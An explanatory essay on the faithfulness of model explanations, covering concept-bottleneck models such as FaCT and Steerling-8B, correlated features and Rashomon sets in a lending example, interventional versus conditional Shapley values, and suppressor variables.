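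On ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 classes, adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. The concepts were also more consistent than the networks' original channels, scoring 0.37 against 0.09 in one comparison. This score measures how similar the highlighted regions are across images, relative to random regions.

Thirty-eight volunteers rated the concepts as easier to interpret than the original channels. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. But the published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or lower without the highlighting, and some of those would probably have scored higher on a second rating anyway.

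Nothing guarantees that the names given to the concepts are right. In one example, FaCT misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, and the researchers identified balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs as concepts that supported both classes. An automatic labelling tool produced matching labels for the balls and jerseys, but the best of its three suggestions for the limbs concept, as picked by the researchers, was "flexible". That concept's contribution is the same number under either name. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful contributions don't guarantee interpretable concepts, and that volunteers could make little sense of some of the concepts.

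### An interpretable language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters. The paper replaces the informal definition of faithfulness with two conditions. Agreement means that the explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the change is of a kind that occurred in training. For a logistic regression, the formula guarantees exact agreement but not validity. For example, the lending formula gives a score even for someone with −1.07 missed payments, which no real applicant could have.

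Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words. Just before its output layer, it splits its internal state into three parts:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible word is the sum of the contributions from the three parts. The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the team built by having language models tag and group millions of documents. The model learns about three times as many unnamed concepts by itself.

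This sum is exact because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be just as exact if every concept had the wrong name or the concept values were random. Editing a concept has an effect only if the remainder stays at its old value, because recalculating the remainder would cancel the edit.

The paper therefore adds requirements, including that the names describe the concepts accurately and that the concepts account for most of each prediction. It treats leakage as a naming failure. If a variable called "sports" also encodes gender, its contribution still predicts the effect of changing the variable, but the name is incomplete.

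After Steerling-8B's main training stages, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the three parts' contributions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a reader could understand. People rated how well the library's names fitted sets of characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for similar but incorrect names. A separate check tested whether each named concept in the trained model promotes words that fit its name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, but the ratings came from another language model.

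None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage into the named concepts. During the first stage of training, the team often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the annotated ones, partly to prevent leakage. The team phased this out in the second stage so that the model would work with its own predictions, as it must in use. The measure of overlap between the named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the team later trained the model to follow instructions.

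Validity was a practical problem too. The team expected to steer the first version by adding a concept's direction to the model's earlier layers, but about a third of the less common concepts didn't become active at any strength. The model's training hadn't included such additions. After the team added them to training, the average score for expressing the target concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

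For explanations in terms of input words, training with some words hidden gives the model a learned state for missing information, which makes hiding a word a fair test. But the reported word scores come from Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a path from the hidden word to the real one. Training doesn't include the blends of the two along that path, and in a non-linear model the score needn't equal the effect of hiding the word.

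The evidence on predictive performance is more encouraging. The team trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. The drop in predictive performance from adding the module didn't grow with scale, and all four interpretability measures improved. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%.

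### Is a partial guarantee worth having?

Madsen and colleagues criticise the belief, which they associate with Rudin, that only models designed to be explained can be explained. They argue that many such designs constrain only part of the model. For example, a neural modular network answers a question by running a readable program such as "find, filter, take the largest number", but each command is a black-box network that may not do what its name suggests. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness.

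They also challenge the word "only". Researchers can train an ordinary language model on text with words removed, which makes deleting words a fair test of an explanation. They can then search for the explanation that does best on that test. This method needs no special architecture, but it replaces a proof with a measurement, and the search can take a lot of computation.

Andreas Madsen later co-wrote the Steerling-8B paper, which answers the first criticism by claiming less. It describes inherent interpretability as a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. How much such a guarantee is worth depends on what it leaves to testing or assumption:

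| Design | Guaranteed | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on embeddings | Effect of each number on the score | Accuracy of predictions | Any meaning given to a single number |
| Soft concept bottleneck with a linear layer | Effect of each concept value on the score | Concept accuracy, leakage | The value carries only what its name says |
| Hard concept bottleneck with a linear layer | The same, with only yes-or-no values | Concept accuracy, location of the evidence | The answer rests on the right evidence |
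| FaCT | Sums from pixels to concepts and from concepts to class scores | Effect of deleting concepts, consistency, user ratings | The names |
| Steerling-8B | Sum of named, unnamed and remaining parts | Names, share of the remainder | Named concepts carry nothing else |

The guarantee is useful for finding mistakes. If the lender's model refuses someone because it wrongly classified them as unemployed, the list of contributions shows how much that error lowered their score, and an officer can check the fact. A single network that went straight from the letter to a decision would not give the officer a specific fact to check. The list is much less useful when every concept is correct and the hidden information determined the decision, as with the applicant who wrote about gambling. That applicant would see a smaller contribution from steady work and have no way to learn why.

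Madsen and colleagues accept that linear regression can count as intrinsically interpretable, and they praise organisations that choose a model for this reason, provided the organisations also measure whether its explanations are faithful. For the original lending model, comparing the contributions with changes in the score is enough to show that they are faithful to the model. With learned features, the same check would pass even if every feature's name were wrong, so the lender also has to test the network that produces the features.

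## When features are correlated

The lending model's original features have accurate names and don't require a neural network, but such features can still overlap. When they do, the fitted weights may be largely arbitrary. Critics also object that an explanation that changes one feature but not its near-copy describes borrowers who don't exist. These objections need different answers, though people often treat them as one, because the first is about choosing a model and the second is about explaining a model the lender has already chosen.

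### Weights that the data barely determine

Suppose the lender records card utilisation twice, as the figure on the latest statement and as a three-month average. Our applicant is at 70% on both. The three models below differ only in their weights for these two figures.

| Weights (statement, three-month) | Statement contribution | Three-month contribution | Total | Total if the three-month figure were 40% |
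|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.02, 0.02 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.10, −0.06 | 7.0 | −4.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Each list describes its own model exactly and passes the removal test. Mumuni and Mumuni write that when features are collinear, meaning that one is a function of another, coefficients no longer adequately show a feature's contribution to the output. This is wrong if "contribution" means contribution to a particular model's output, but right if it means something that all good models of the same data would share.

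If the two figures were identical for every past borrower, the three models would give each of those borrowers the same score, and more loans of the same kind could not separate them. If the figures are nearly identical, the only evidence comes from the small differences between them. For two features with equal spread and a correlation of ρ,

variance of each weight = v / (1 − ρ²)

variance of the sum of the weights = 2v / (1 + ρ)

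where v is the variance that each weight would have without the correlation. The factor 1 / (1 − ρ²), called the variance inflation factor, is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. The variance of the sum shrinks from 2v towards v, because an overestimate of one weight goes with an underestimate of the other. These formulas come from ordinary linear regression. They also hold approximately for logistic regression on large samples, if loans with predicted probabilities near one half count most in calculating the spreads and the correlation.

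Suppose the best-fitting weights are 0.02 and 0.02, and each would have a standard error of 0.006 if the two figures were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is about 0.043, and the 95% interval for each weight runs from −0.06 to 0.10. The interval for their sum is much narrower, from 0.028 to 0.052. The lender can be confident that high utilisation is associated with default in its data, but it has almost no idea how to divide the weight between the two figures.

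### How penalties settle the split

Many fitting programs choose between such pairs of weights by penalizing large weights. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For the three pairs in the table, that sum is 0.0016, 0.0008 and 0.0136, so if the models fit equally well, ridge selects the even split. A lasso penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. It rules out the pair with opposite signs but doesn't distinguish between the other two. When the features are near-duplicates, the choice then depends on a slight difference in fit, and lasso tends to keep one feature and set the other's weight to zero. With a new sample of loans, it could keep the other feature instead.

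The ridge penalty depends on the units, so an even split doesn't show that the two figures matter equally. If the lender recorded the three-month figure as a fraction and left the statement figure's units unchanged, ridge would assign almost all of the 2.8 contribution to the statement figure.

Spreading weight across correlated features can still be useful. In their simulated drug-response experiment, Chen and colleagues also compared the lasso model with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The elastic net's ordinary contributions recovered more of the 40 true genes than the lasso model's. They worked about as well as the lasso model's Shapley values when those accounted for correlations. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the Shapley calculation took six hours.

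### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called the general problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member" of that set.

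Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often explanations conflict when models agree on the predicted class. The study covered 93,510 pairwise comparisons across 24 data sets, with features ranked by their SHAP values. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. The conflicts were mostly between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In the paper's example, a tree model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in the tree model and age in the logistic regression.

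Models of the same kind agreed perfectly when trained on the same split of the data, but a logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one best set of weights, so fitting it twice to the same data has to give the same explanation. Thackshanaramana's theoretical argument assumes that models of the same kind that agree on more and more data must approach the same function, and therefore the same SHAP values. This assumption fails for linear models with duplicated features. The three lending models agree on every applicant whose two utilisation figures match, however many there are, but give different feature contributions.

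Neural networks trained on the same data can differ because training involves random choices. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, changing one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the order of the training data, but these fewer networks disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, they also generally overlapped least in the features that explanation methods ranked highest. The number of near-optimal networks is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

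Some tests of explanations would miss these differences. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a kind of test that rewards the same explanation for every two-feature linear model whose weights are positive and in the same order. Such a test would not distinguish utilisation weights of 0.03 and 0.01 from weights of 0.021 and 0.019, even though our applicant's contributions are 2.1 and 0.7 in the first model and about 1.5 and 1.3 in the second.

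The differences also affect advice to borrowers. If a borrower lowers the three-month figure by 20 points and the statement figure stays the same, the score falls by 0.4 with weights of 0.02 and 0.02 but rises by 1.2 with weights of 0.10 and −0.06.

### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

The objection about impossible borrowers applies even when nobody doubts the weights. To calculate a Shapley value, one needs the average score when only some of the features are known. There are two common ways to fill in the rest:

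- The interventional (or marginal) method draws the unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones.
- The conditional (or observational) method draws them only from people who share the known values.

Take the model with weights of 0.04 and 0, and suppose the two utilisation figures are exact duplicates. Our applicant's 70% contributes 1.6 more than the average applicant's 30%. The table shows how far the expected score is above average, given what is known:

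| Known figures | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Statement only | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Three-month only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Under the interventional method, the statement figure adds 1.6 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1.6 and the other figure's is 0. Under the conditional method, whichever figure comes first adds 1.6 and the second adds nothing, because knowing one figure reveals the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each figure a Shapley value of 0.8.

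Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value for any correlation ρ between two features of a linear model:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are distances from the average in standard deviations, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights per standard deviation. Both utilisation figures have a standard deviation of 20 points, and our applicant is two standard deviations above average on each, so x₁ = x₂ = 2. The model has β₁ = 0.8 and β₂ = 0, which makes the contributions 1.6 and 0. With a correlation of 0.5, the conditional values are 1.2 and 0.4, partway between those contributions and an even split of 0.8 each.

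With exact duplicates, the formula gives 0.8 and 0.8 for all three lending models. The interventional values are 1.6 and 0, 0.8 and 0.8, or 4.0 and −2.4, depending on the model. Choosing between the two methods therefore means deciding whether an explanation should distinguish between models whose predictions match for every real applicant.

### The case for each method

For a linear score, the interventional value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, the same contribution as in earlier sections. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend it with a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into a program. The real features may influence each other, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered. Changing one of those numbers by hand doesn't change the others,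 so the others should keep their usual distribution, and nobody needs to know how the real features are related. Janzing and colleagues consider it a failure that the conditional method gives half the credit to a duplicate that the program ignores.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead ask what prediction to expect when only some of the features are known. The conditional average is the best guess because it minimizes expected squared error. Lundberg and Lee also used the conditional average to define SHAP, but their software approximated it by treating features as independent. Aas and colleagues warn that this approximation can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model.

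Both groups tested their methods on linear models, and each found that its own worked best. Aas and colleagues simulated three features with correlations from 0 to 0.98. The standard SHAP approximation did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05, but they counted any departure from the conditional values as an error. Janzing and colleagues used simulated data and smartphone motion data, and counted any departure from weight times distance from the average as an error, which makes the interventional method right by definition. Because the two groups measured error against different quantities, their experiments can't show which quantity an explanation should report.

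Chen and colleagues argue from their loan and drug-response experiments that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. For loan refusals, the law on denial notices also favours interventional values, because a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. A list based on conditional values could include the three-month figure even though its weight was zero.

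An auditor might want that indirect credit. Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but conditional values still gave it importance because it correlates with the features in the model. The same method could show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers excluded. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could find such proxies too.

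### Objections to both methods

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They object to conditional values partly because the result depends on which features someone lists. They prove that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the credit given to the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

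To see the size of the effect in the lending model, suppose utilisation and missed payments have a correlation of 0.5, and ignore credit history. Together the two features put our applicant 2.8 above average.

| | Conditional, utilisation listed once | Conditional, utilisation listed twice | Interventional, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Utilisation, all entries | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.60 |

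Listing utilisation twice reduces the attribution to missed payments. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results if only one auditor lists a sensitive feature's exact proxy as a separate feature.

Critics object that the interventional method runs the model on combinations of values absent from its training data. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, changing it alone produces an impossible case. The model's output for that case may be irrelevant to real people, but it still affects the explanation.

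Rozenfeld, who favours interventional values, concedes this problem in a second paper, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024). Its example is a line whose slope changes at zero, with a second feature that records whether the first is positive. Varying the two features independently mixes the slope for positive values into the explanation of negative ones, because the model contains a term that multiplies the features together. In an additive score, the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another, so impossible combinations can't distort the contributions.

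This largely answers the objection for the original lending model, but not the objection about arbitrary weights. A few applicants do have utilisation of 70% on the latest statement and a three-month figure of 40%. The three models give such an applicant utilisation totals of 2.8, 2.2 and 4.6, and the lender has few similar past borrowers to show which model is best.

Rozenfeld objects that conditional values treat correlation as causation. If the statement figure caused the three-month figure, a causal version of the Shapley value would give the statement figure 1.6 and the three-month figure 0. If the causation ran the other way, the values would be swapped. The conditional values, 0.8 and 0.8, are the average of these two results, but possibly neither figure caused the other. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method is fundamentally flawed, while the problems with the interventional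 method are practical.

That conclusion depends on Rozenfeld's premise that explanation is ultimately about causes. People who use conditional values can reply that they are measuring information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mostly uses conditional values, distinguishes a model's dependence on the information in a feature from its algebraic dependence on the feature. For example, a duplicate feature with zero weight contains the same information as the original, even though the model has no algebraic dependence on it.

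*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which the split depends on why the features are correlated. For a linear model with two features, the causal values equal the interventional ones if the features share a common cause, and the conditional ones if each feature influences the other. The lender's two figures come from the same card balances, so this method would give 1.6 and 0. The method requires causal knowledge that many model developers don't have.

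Researchers still disagree about which method to use. The paper on the software package *shapr* (2025) warns that interventional values are misleading when features are highly dependent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) keeps Chen and colleagues' distinction and compares both methods on four prediction tasks with US census data. Interventional values better explain what a particular linear model did with an application, because they follow the formula that produced the score. The conditional method's equal split is more useful for learning what information was available to any model of the same data.

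### Reporting one total for the group

The lender could add the contributions of the two utilisation figures and report only the total. If both figures equal x, the total measured from zero is (w₁ + w₂)x, which depends on the sum of the weights, and the data determine that sum well. With the standard errors from the earlier example, the 95% interval for our applicant's total runs from 2.0 to 3.6, while the interval for either figure's contribution alone runs from −4.4 to 7.2.

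The total is less stable when the figures differ. If the three-month figure is lower than the statement figure by d, the total is

(w₁ + w₂)x − w₂d

and the poorly determined weight w₂ matters again. A group total therefore works well for typical applicants but not for those whose figures diverge.

Aas and colleagues propose grouping correlated features and adding up the Shapley values within each group. For a model of mortgage default, they sorted 28 features of customers' bank transactions into 12 groups and used the same groups for every customer. They point out that a list of the ten most important features could leave out several correlated features whose combined Shapley value is large enough to be on it.

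Grouping features still leaves the choice of which Shapley value to use. For one mortgage customer, whose risk was predicted by an ensemble of trees, the group that raised the predicted risk most under Aas and colleagues' conditional method lowered it most under the standard approximation. For a linear score, an interventional total also has the advantage of staying the same when a duplicate feature is added to the list, unlike the conditional total in the table above.

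### Dropping features

The lender could also remove the three-month figure and refit the model. The remaining utilisation weight would be about 0.04, with a narrow interval, and the explanation would no longer depend on an arbitrary split. In work on French motor insurance data, Rozenfeld likewise left out population density because it was so highly correlated with the area code.

Huber and colleagues warn that removing features without causal knowledge may discard a cause and keep its effect. The lender would also lose any information in the differences between the two figures. The new explanation would be faithful to the smaller model, but the three-month figure could still be related to default even though the explanation omits it. A lasso model has the same limitation, although its fitting program selects the features.

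### Showing intervals

An interval from −0.06 to 0.10 is a reason not to interpret a single weight. But readers who see two wide intervals could also conclude that utilisation doesn't help predict default, so the lender should also report the interval for the sum. Intervals may not be available for a model with a ridge penalty, as Huber and colleagues note.

Mumuni and Mumuni recommend commonality analysis, which divides the variation that a linear regression explains into parts unique to each feature and parts that features share. If each utilisation figure explained 20% of the variation alone, and the two together also explained 20%, the unique parts would be zero and the shared part 20%. That would show that the figures are interchangeable in the data, but it wouldn't explain any one applicant's score.

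An interval describes how much the weights might have varied with another sample of loans. But if the lender uses weights of 0.10 and −0.06, the statement figure contributes exactly 7.0 to our applicant's score, however wide the interval is.

### Reporting several models

*VAR* (2025) surveys work that measures a feature's importance across all near-optimal models instead of just one, along with interactive tools for exploring these sets of models. Thackshanaramana proposes a score that estimates, for each case, whether equally good models would give a similar explanation. Gabriel Laberge and others suggest keeping only the rankings on which such models agree. The three lending models agree that utilisation as a whole contributes more than missed payments, by 2.8 to 1.6, but disagree on which of the two utilisation figures matters more. A report that kept only the agreed rankings would therefore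 rank utilisation above missed payments and leave the two utilisation figures unranked.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats the choice among near-optimal models as a developer's decision with real-world consequences. The relevant explanation for a refused applicant is still that of the model the lender used, even if most of the alternatives would have produced different reasons. The alternatives are more useful to the lender before it scores anyone. If weights of 0.02 and 0.02 predict default as well as 0.10 and −0.06, the lender can choose the first pair, which doesn't penalise borrowers for reducing their three-month utilisation.

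## What a weight says about the outcome in the world

With enough past loans, a lender can estimate its model's weights precisely, even for correlated features. But a precisely estimated weight doesn't necessarily show how its feature is related to default, because a feature can have a large weight and no association with default.

### A feature that cancels noise

The simplest example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat. A second sensor records only the heartbeat:

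x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

A model with weights w₁ and w₂ computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d

The heartbeat cancels only if w₂ = −w₁, so the weights that recover the signal are 1 and −1. They are equal in size, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

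A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two experimental conditions differ on the first sensor but not on the second, and the noise in the two sensors is correlated. In the best linear classifier, the second sensor has twice the weight of the first. Both weights are positive, so you can't tell from the signs which sensor is the suppressor.

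Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a medical version. A marker's normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the marker averages 10 in healthy women and 14 in healthy men, and the disease adds 4. Individual values follow a normal curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. Half the patients are men, and half of each sex have the disease. The log-odds of disease are then

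score = marker − 12 − 4 × male

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A marker level of 14, the average for all patients, is typical of a woman with the disease or a man without it. The model gives the woman a probability of 0.88 and the man 0.12. Measured from the average patient, whose score is 0, the contributions are:

| | Woman, marker 14 | Man, marker 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0 | 0 |
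| Sex | +2 | −2 |
| Score | 2 | −2 |

The list attributes both scores entirely to sex, which has no association with the disease. Wilming and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees this could conclude that sex correlates with the disease or even causes it. A clinician who knows that sex and the disease are unrelated might instead distrust a good model. The model classifies 84% of patients correctly with the sex term, while the best rule based on the marker alone is correct for 74%.

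The weight of −4 correctly indicates that, among people with the same marker level, men are less likely to have the disease. In general, a weight compares people who match on every other feature in the model. We can read its sign as the direction of the feature's own association with the outcome only if we assume that the features are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true of brain recordings. They write that, without this assumption, non-zero weights on both sensors show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

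### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues also proposed a way to convert weights into something that does show where the signal is. They call a classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the condition that produced them. A forward model instead describes how the condition shows up in each measurement. For a model with a single score, the forward model's coefficients, called the activation pattern, are proportional to the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights:

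pattern for feature j = cov(xⱼ, x₁)w₁ + cov(xⱼ, x₂)w₂ + … = cov(xⱼ, score)

In the medical example, the marker has a variance of 12, "male" has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is

marker: 12 × 1 + 1 × (−4) = 8

male: 1 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = 0

This correctly shows that the marker is related to the disease and sex is not.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated data sets with 64 sensors each. The patterns they derived from logistic regressions had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map of the signal. The correlations for the weights themselves were much lower, at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. A lasso model has fewer weights to misread, but it may still need a suppressor to predict well.

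The activation pattern no longer describes the model's computation. Changing "male" from 1 to 0 in a patient's record raises the score by 4, although the pattern for sex is zero, and nobody can calculate the score from the pattern values 8 and 0. A feature can also have a nonzero pattern when the model ignores it. If a lender records utilisation twice and its model uses only one of the two identical figures, both have the same pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (2021) used activation patterns to find which areas of the cortex "contributed to the decision" of a speech decoder. Strictly, the pattern identifies areas whose activity varies with the decoder's output, and such an area could have a weight of zero.

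For some models, the pattern doesn't depend on the weights at all. Haufe and colleagues show that for a linear regression fitted by least squares to one outcome, it is proportional to each feature's covariance with the outcome, which anyone can calculate without fitting a model. Logistic regression has a similar property. At the best-fitting weights, if there is an intercept and no penalty, the gaps between recorded outcomes and predicted probabilities satisfy

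sum over all cases of (outcome − probability) × xⱼ = 0

for every feature, and the gaps themselves also sum to zero. A feature's covariance with the predicted probability therefore equals its covariance with the recorded outcome. A lender that used probabilities instead of log-odds to calculate the pattern would learn nothing that wasn't already in a simple table of its past loans.

### A benchmark with known answers

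Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark to test which explanation methods highlight suppressors. They generated 100 data sets at each of five signal levels, starting at zero. Each set contained 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A logistic regression trained on 800 of the images could use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. At the strongest signal level, it classified new images almost perfectly.

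The researchers then compared each method's highest-ranked pixels with the pixels that differed between the classes. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pixel that differed ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Result when the images contained a clear signal |
|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Consistently best, close to 1 at the strongest signal |
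| Correlation of each pixel with the model's output | Next best, but more variable |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME and two versions of permutation importance | Levelled off near 0.6 |

FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the activation pattern to neural networks. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's errors increase.

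The activation pattern's result is largely built into the benchmark, which counts a pixel as important if it is statistically related to the class. In this linear setting, the pattern estimates that relationship. A method that approximates a linear model should reproduce its weights, including those of suppressors, so LIME's low score doesn't show that it misrepresented the model. The benchmark does show that someone who uses LIME to find out which pixels are related to the class will often be wrong.

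The best methods also revealed little about single cases. For one image that Wilming and colleagues examined, the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution closely matched those methods' maps for the whole data set and barely resembled the image itself.

The researchers don't claim that their figures apply to other data, and there is some evidence that suppressors are often a smaller problem. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples had unusually weak signals. They added artificial signals of varying strength to resting brain recordings from a patient with epilepsy and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Channels without a signal were a problem only when the added signals were weak, and they rarely appeared among the ten highest-ranked channels. But the recordings came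 from one patient, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that it isn't easy to tell whether a real data set is one of the safe cases.

### Which methods give a suppressor zero

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced simulation with algebra. They studied two features whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only the first feature is related to the outcome. The weights of the best classifier are in the ratio

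w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight is therefore zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be arbitrarily large if the suppressor varies much less than the noise it cancels.

LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give this suppressor a non-zero value. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would reverse a decision, do too. The activation pattern and FIRM give it zero, because they use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

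Both common versions of SHAP also give the suppressor credit, so using correlations isn't enough by itself. For the man with a marker level of 14, the interventional values are the contributions in the table, 0 for the marker and −2 for sex. For the conditional values, the expected score is 0 given only his sex, 0 given only his marker level, and −2 given both. The Shapley value splits the −2 equally, so each feature gets −1. The conditional version therefore still gives sex a nonzero contribution, and it now gives a negative contribution to a marker level that is exactly average.

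Non-linear models need a different method because the relevant features can change from case to case. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces one called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as LIME produces, then calculates how each feature varies with that approximation's output across real training cases, with the most similar cases counting most. In a small example where the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, the researchers prove that PatternLocal gives a suppressor a score of zero, while the linear approximation generally doesn't.

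The researchers also tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 images of shapes like Tetris pieces. It generally did best on the two non-linear tasks. The exception was a task with correlated noise where the shapes could move and rotate, on which two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Because these filters don't use the model at all, that test mainly measures how well a method finds the shapes. The researchers also tuned each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the correct answers on separate images, which users with real data can't do because they don't have the correct answers. PatternLocal also needs training cases similar to the one being explained, and features that mean the same thing in each case. These conditions are easier to meet with brain scans than with ordinary photographs.

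### Does the model use the suppressor?

These results do not show that a linear model's contributions are unfaithful. The medical model multiplies "male" by −4, so an explanation that left out sex could not account for the score of −2 given to the man with a marker level of 14. If a clerk had recorded his sex wrongly, correcting the record would change the model's estimate of his probability of disease from 0.12 to 0.88, and an explanation that gave sex a contribution of zero would offer no reason to check it. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an explanation that hid the suppressor would be unfaithful. It would also do worse on many tests of faithfulness, because removing the suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, as Wilming and colleagues' formulas confirm. The same is true of benchmarks that take a model's own terms as the correct answer.

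Gjølbye and colleagues accept part of this argument. They measured how features vary with the model's output, because using the true label "would explain the task, not the model".

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) answers that it isn't clear what "using" a feature means. Its simplest example has an outcome Y, an unrelated feature X₂, and a second feature X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which gives Y exactly. X₂ has a weight of 1, but the model's output is statistically independent of it. If X₂ changed in the world, X₁ would change by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the output would stay the same.

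The medical model has the same property. Men and women have the same average score because the sex term removes the difference in their baselines. If a hospital deleted that term to stop the model from "using" sex, and then treated every marker level above 14 as positive, half of all healthy men would get a false alarm, compared with about 2% of healthy women. With the term and a cutoff of zero, 16% of healthy men and 16% of healthy women get one. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a non-zero weight on a protected attribute could mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

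Both sides are right, but about different changes. Changing only the database entry for sex changes the score by 4. If a man had been born a woman, his baseline for the marker would also have been lower, and the model would have given him the same score on average. The contributions show the effect of changing the entry, but the effect of being born a different sex also depends on how sex affects the marker, which is not in the model.

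Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to have the "statistical association property", which means that any feature a method marks as important must be associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on, and they say that "interpretable" models also fail to guarantee it. They are right that authors who call linear models interpretable seldom say which interpretations they mean. Their requirement is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which pixels differ between two classes.

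The requirement is less convincing when applied to every purpose. Haufe and colleagues themselves describe a developer who wants to remove the features a model doesn't need. That developer needs to see the suppressors. Wilming and colleagues also concede that knowing a feature's influence on the model can help with debugging, although they think it is insufficient without the data.

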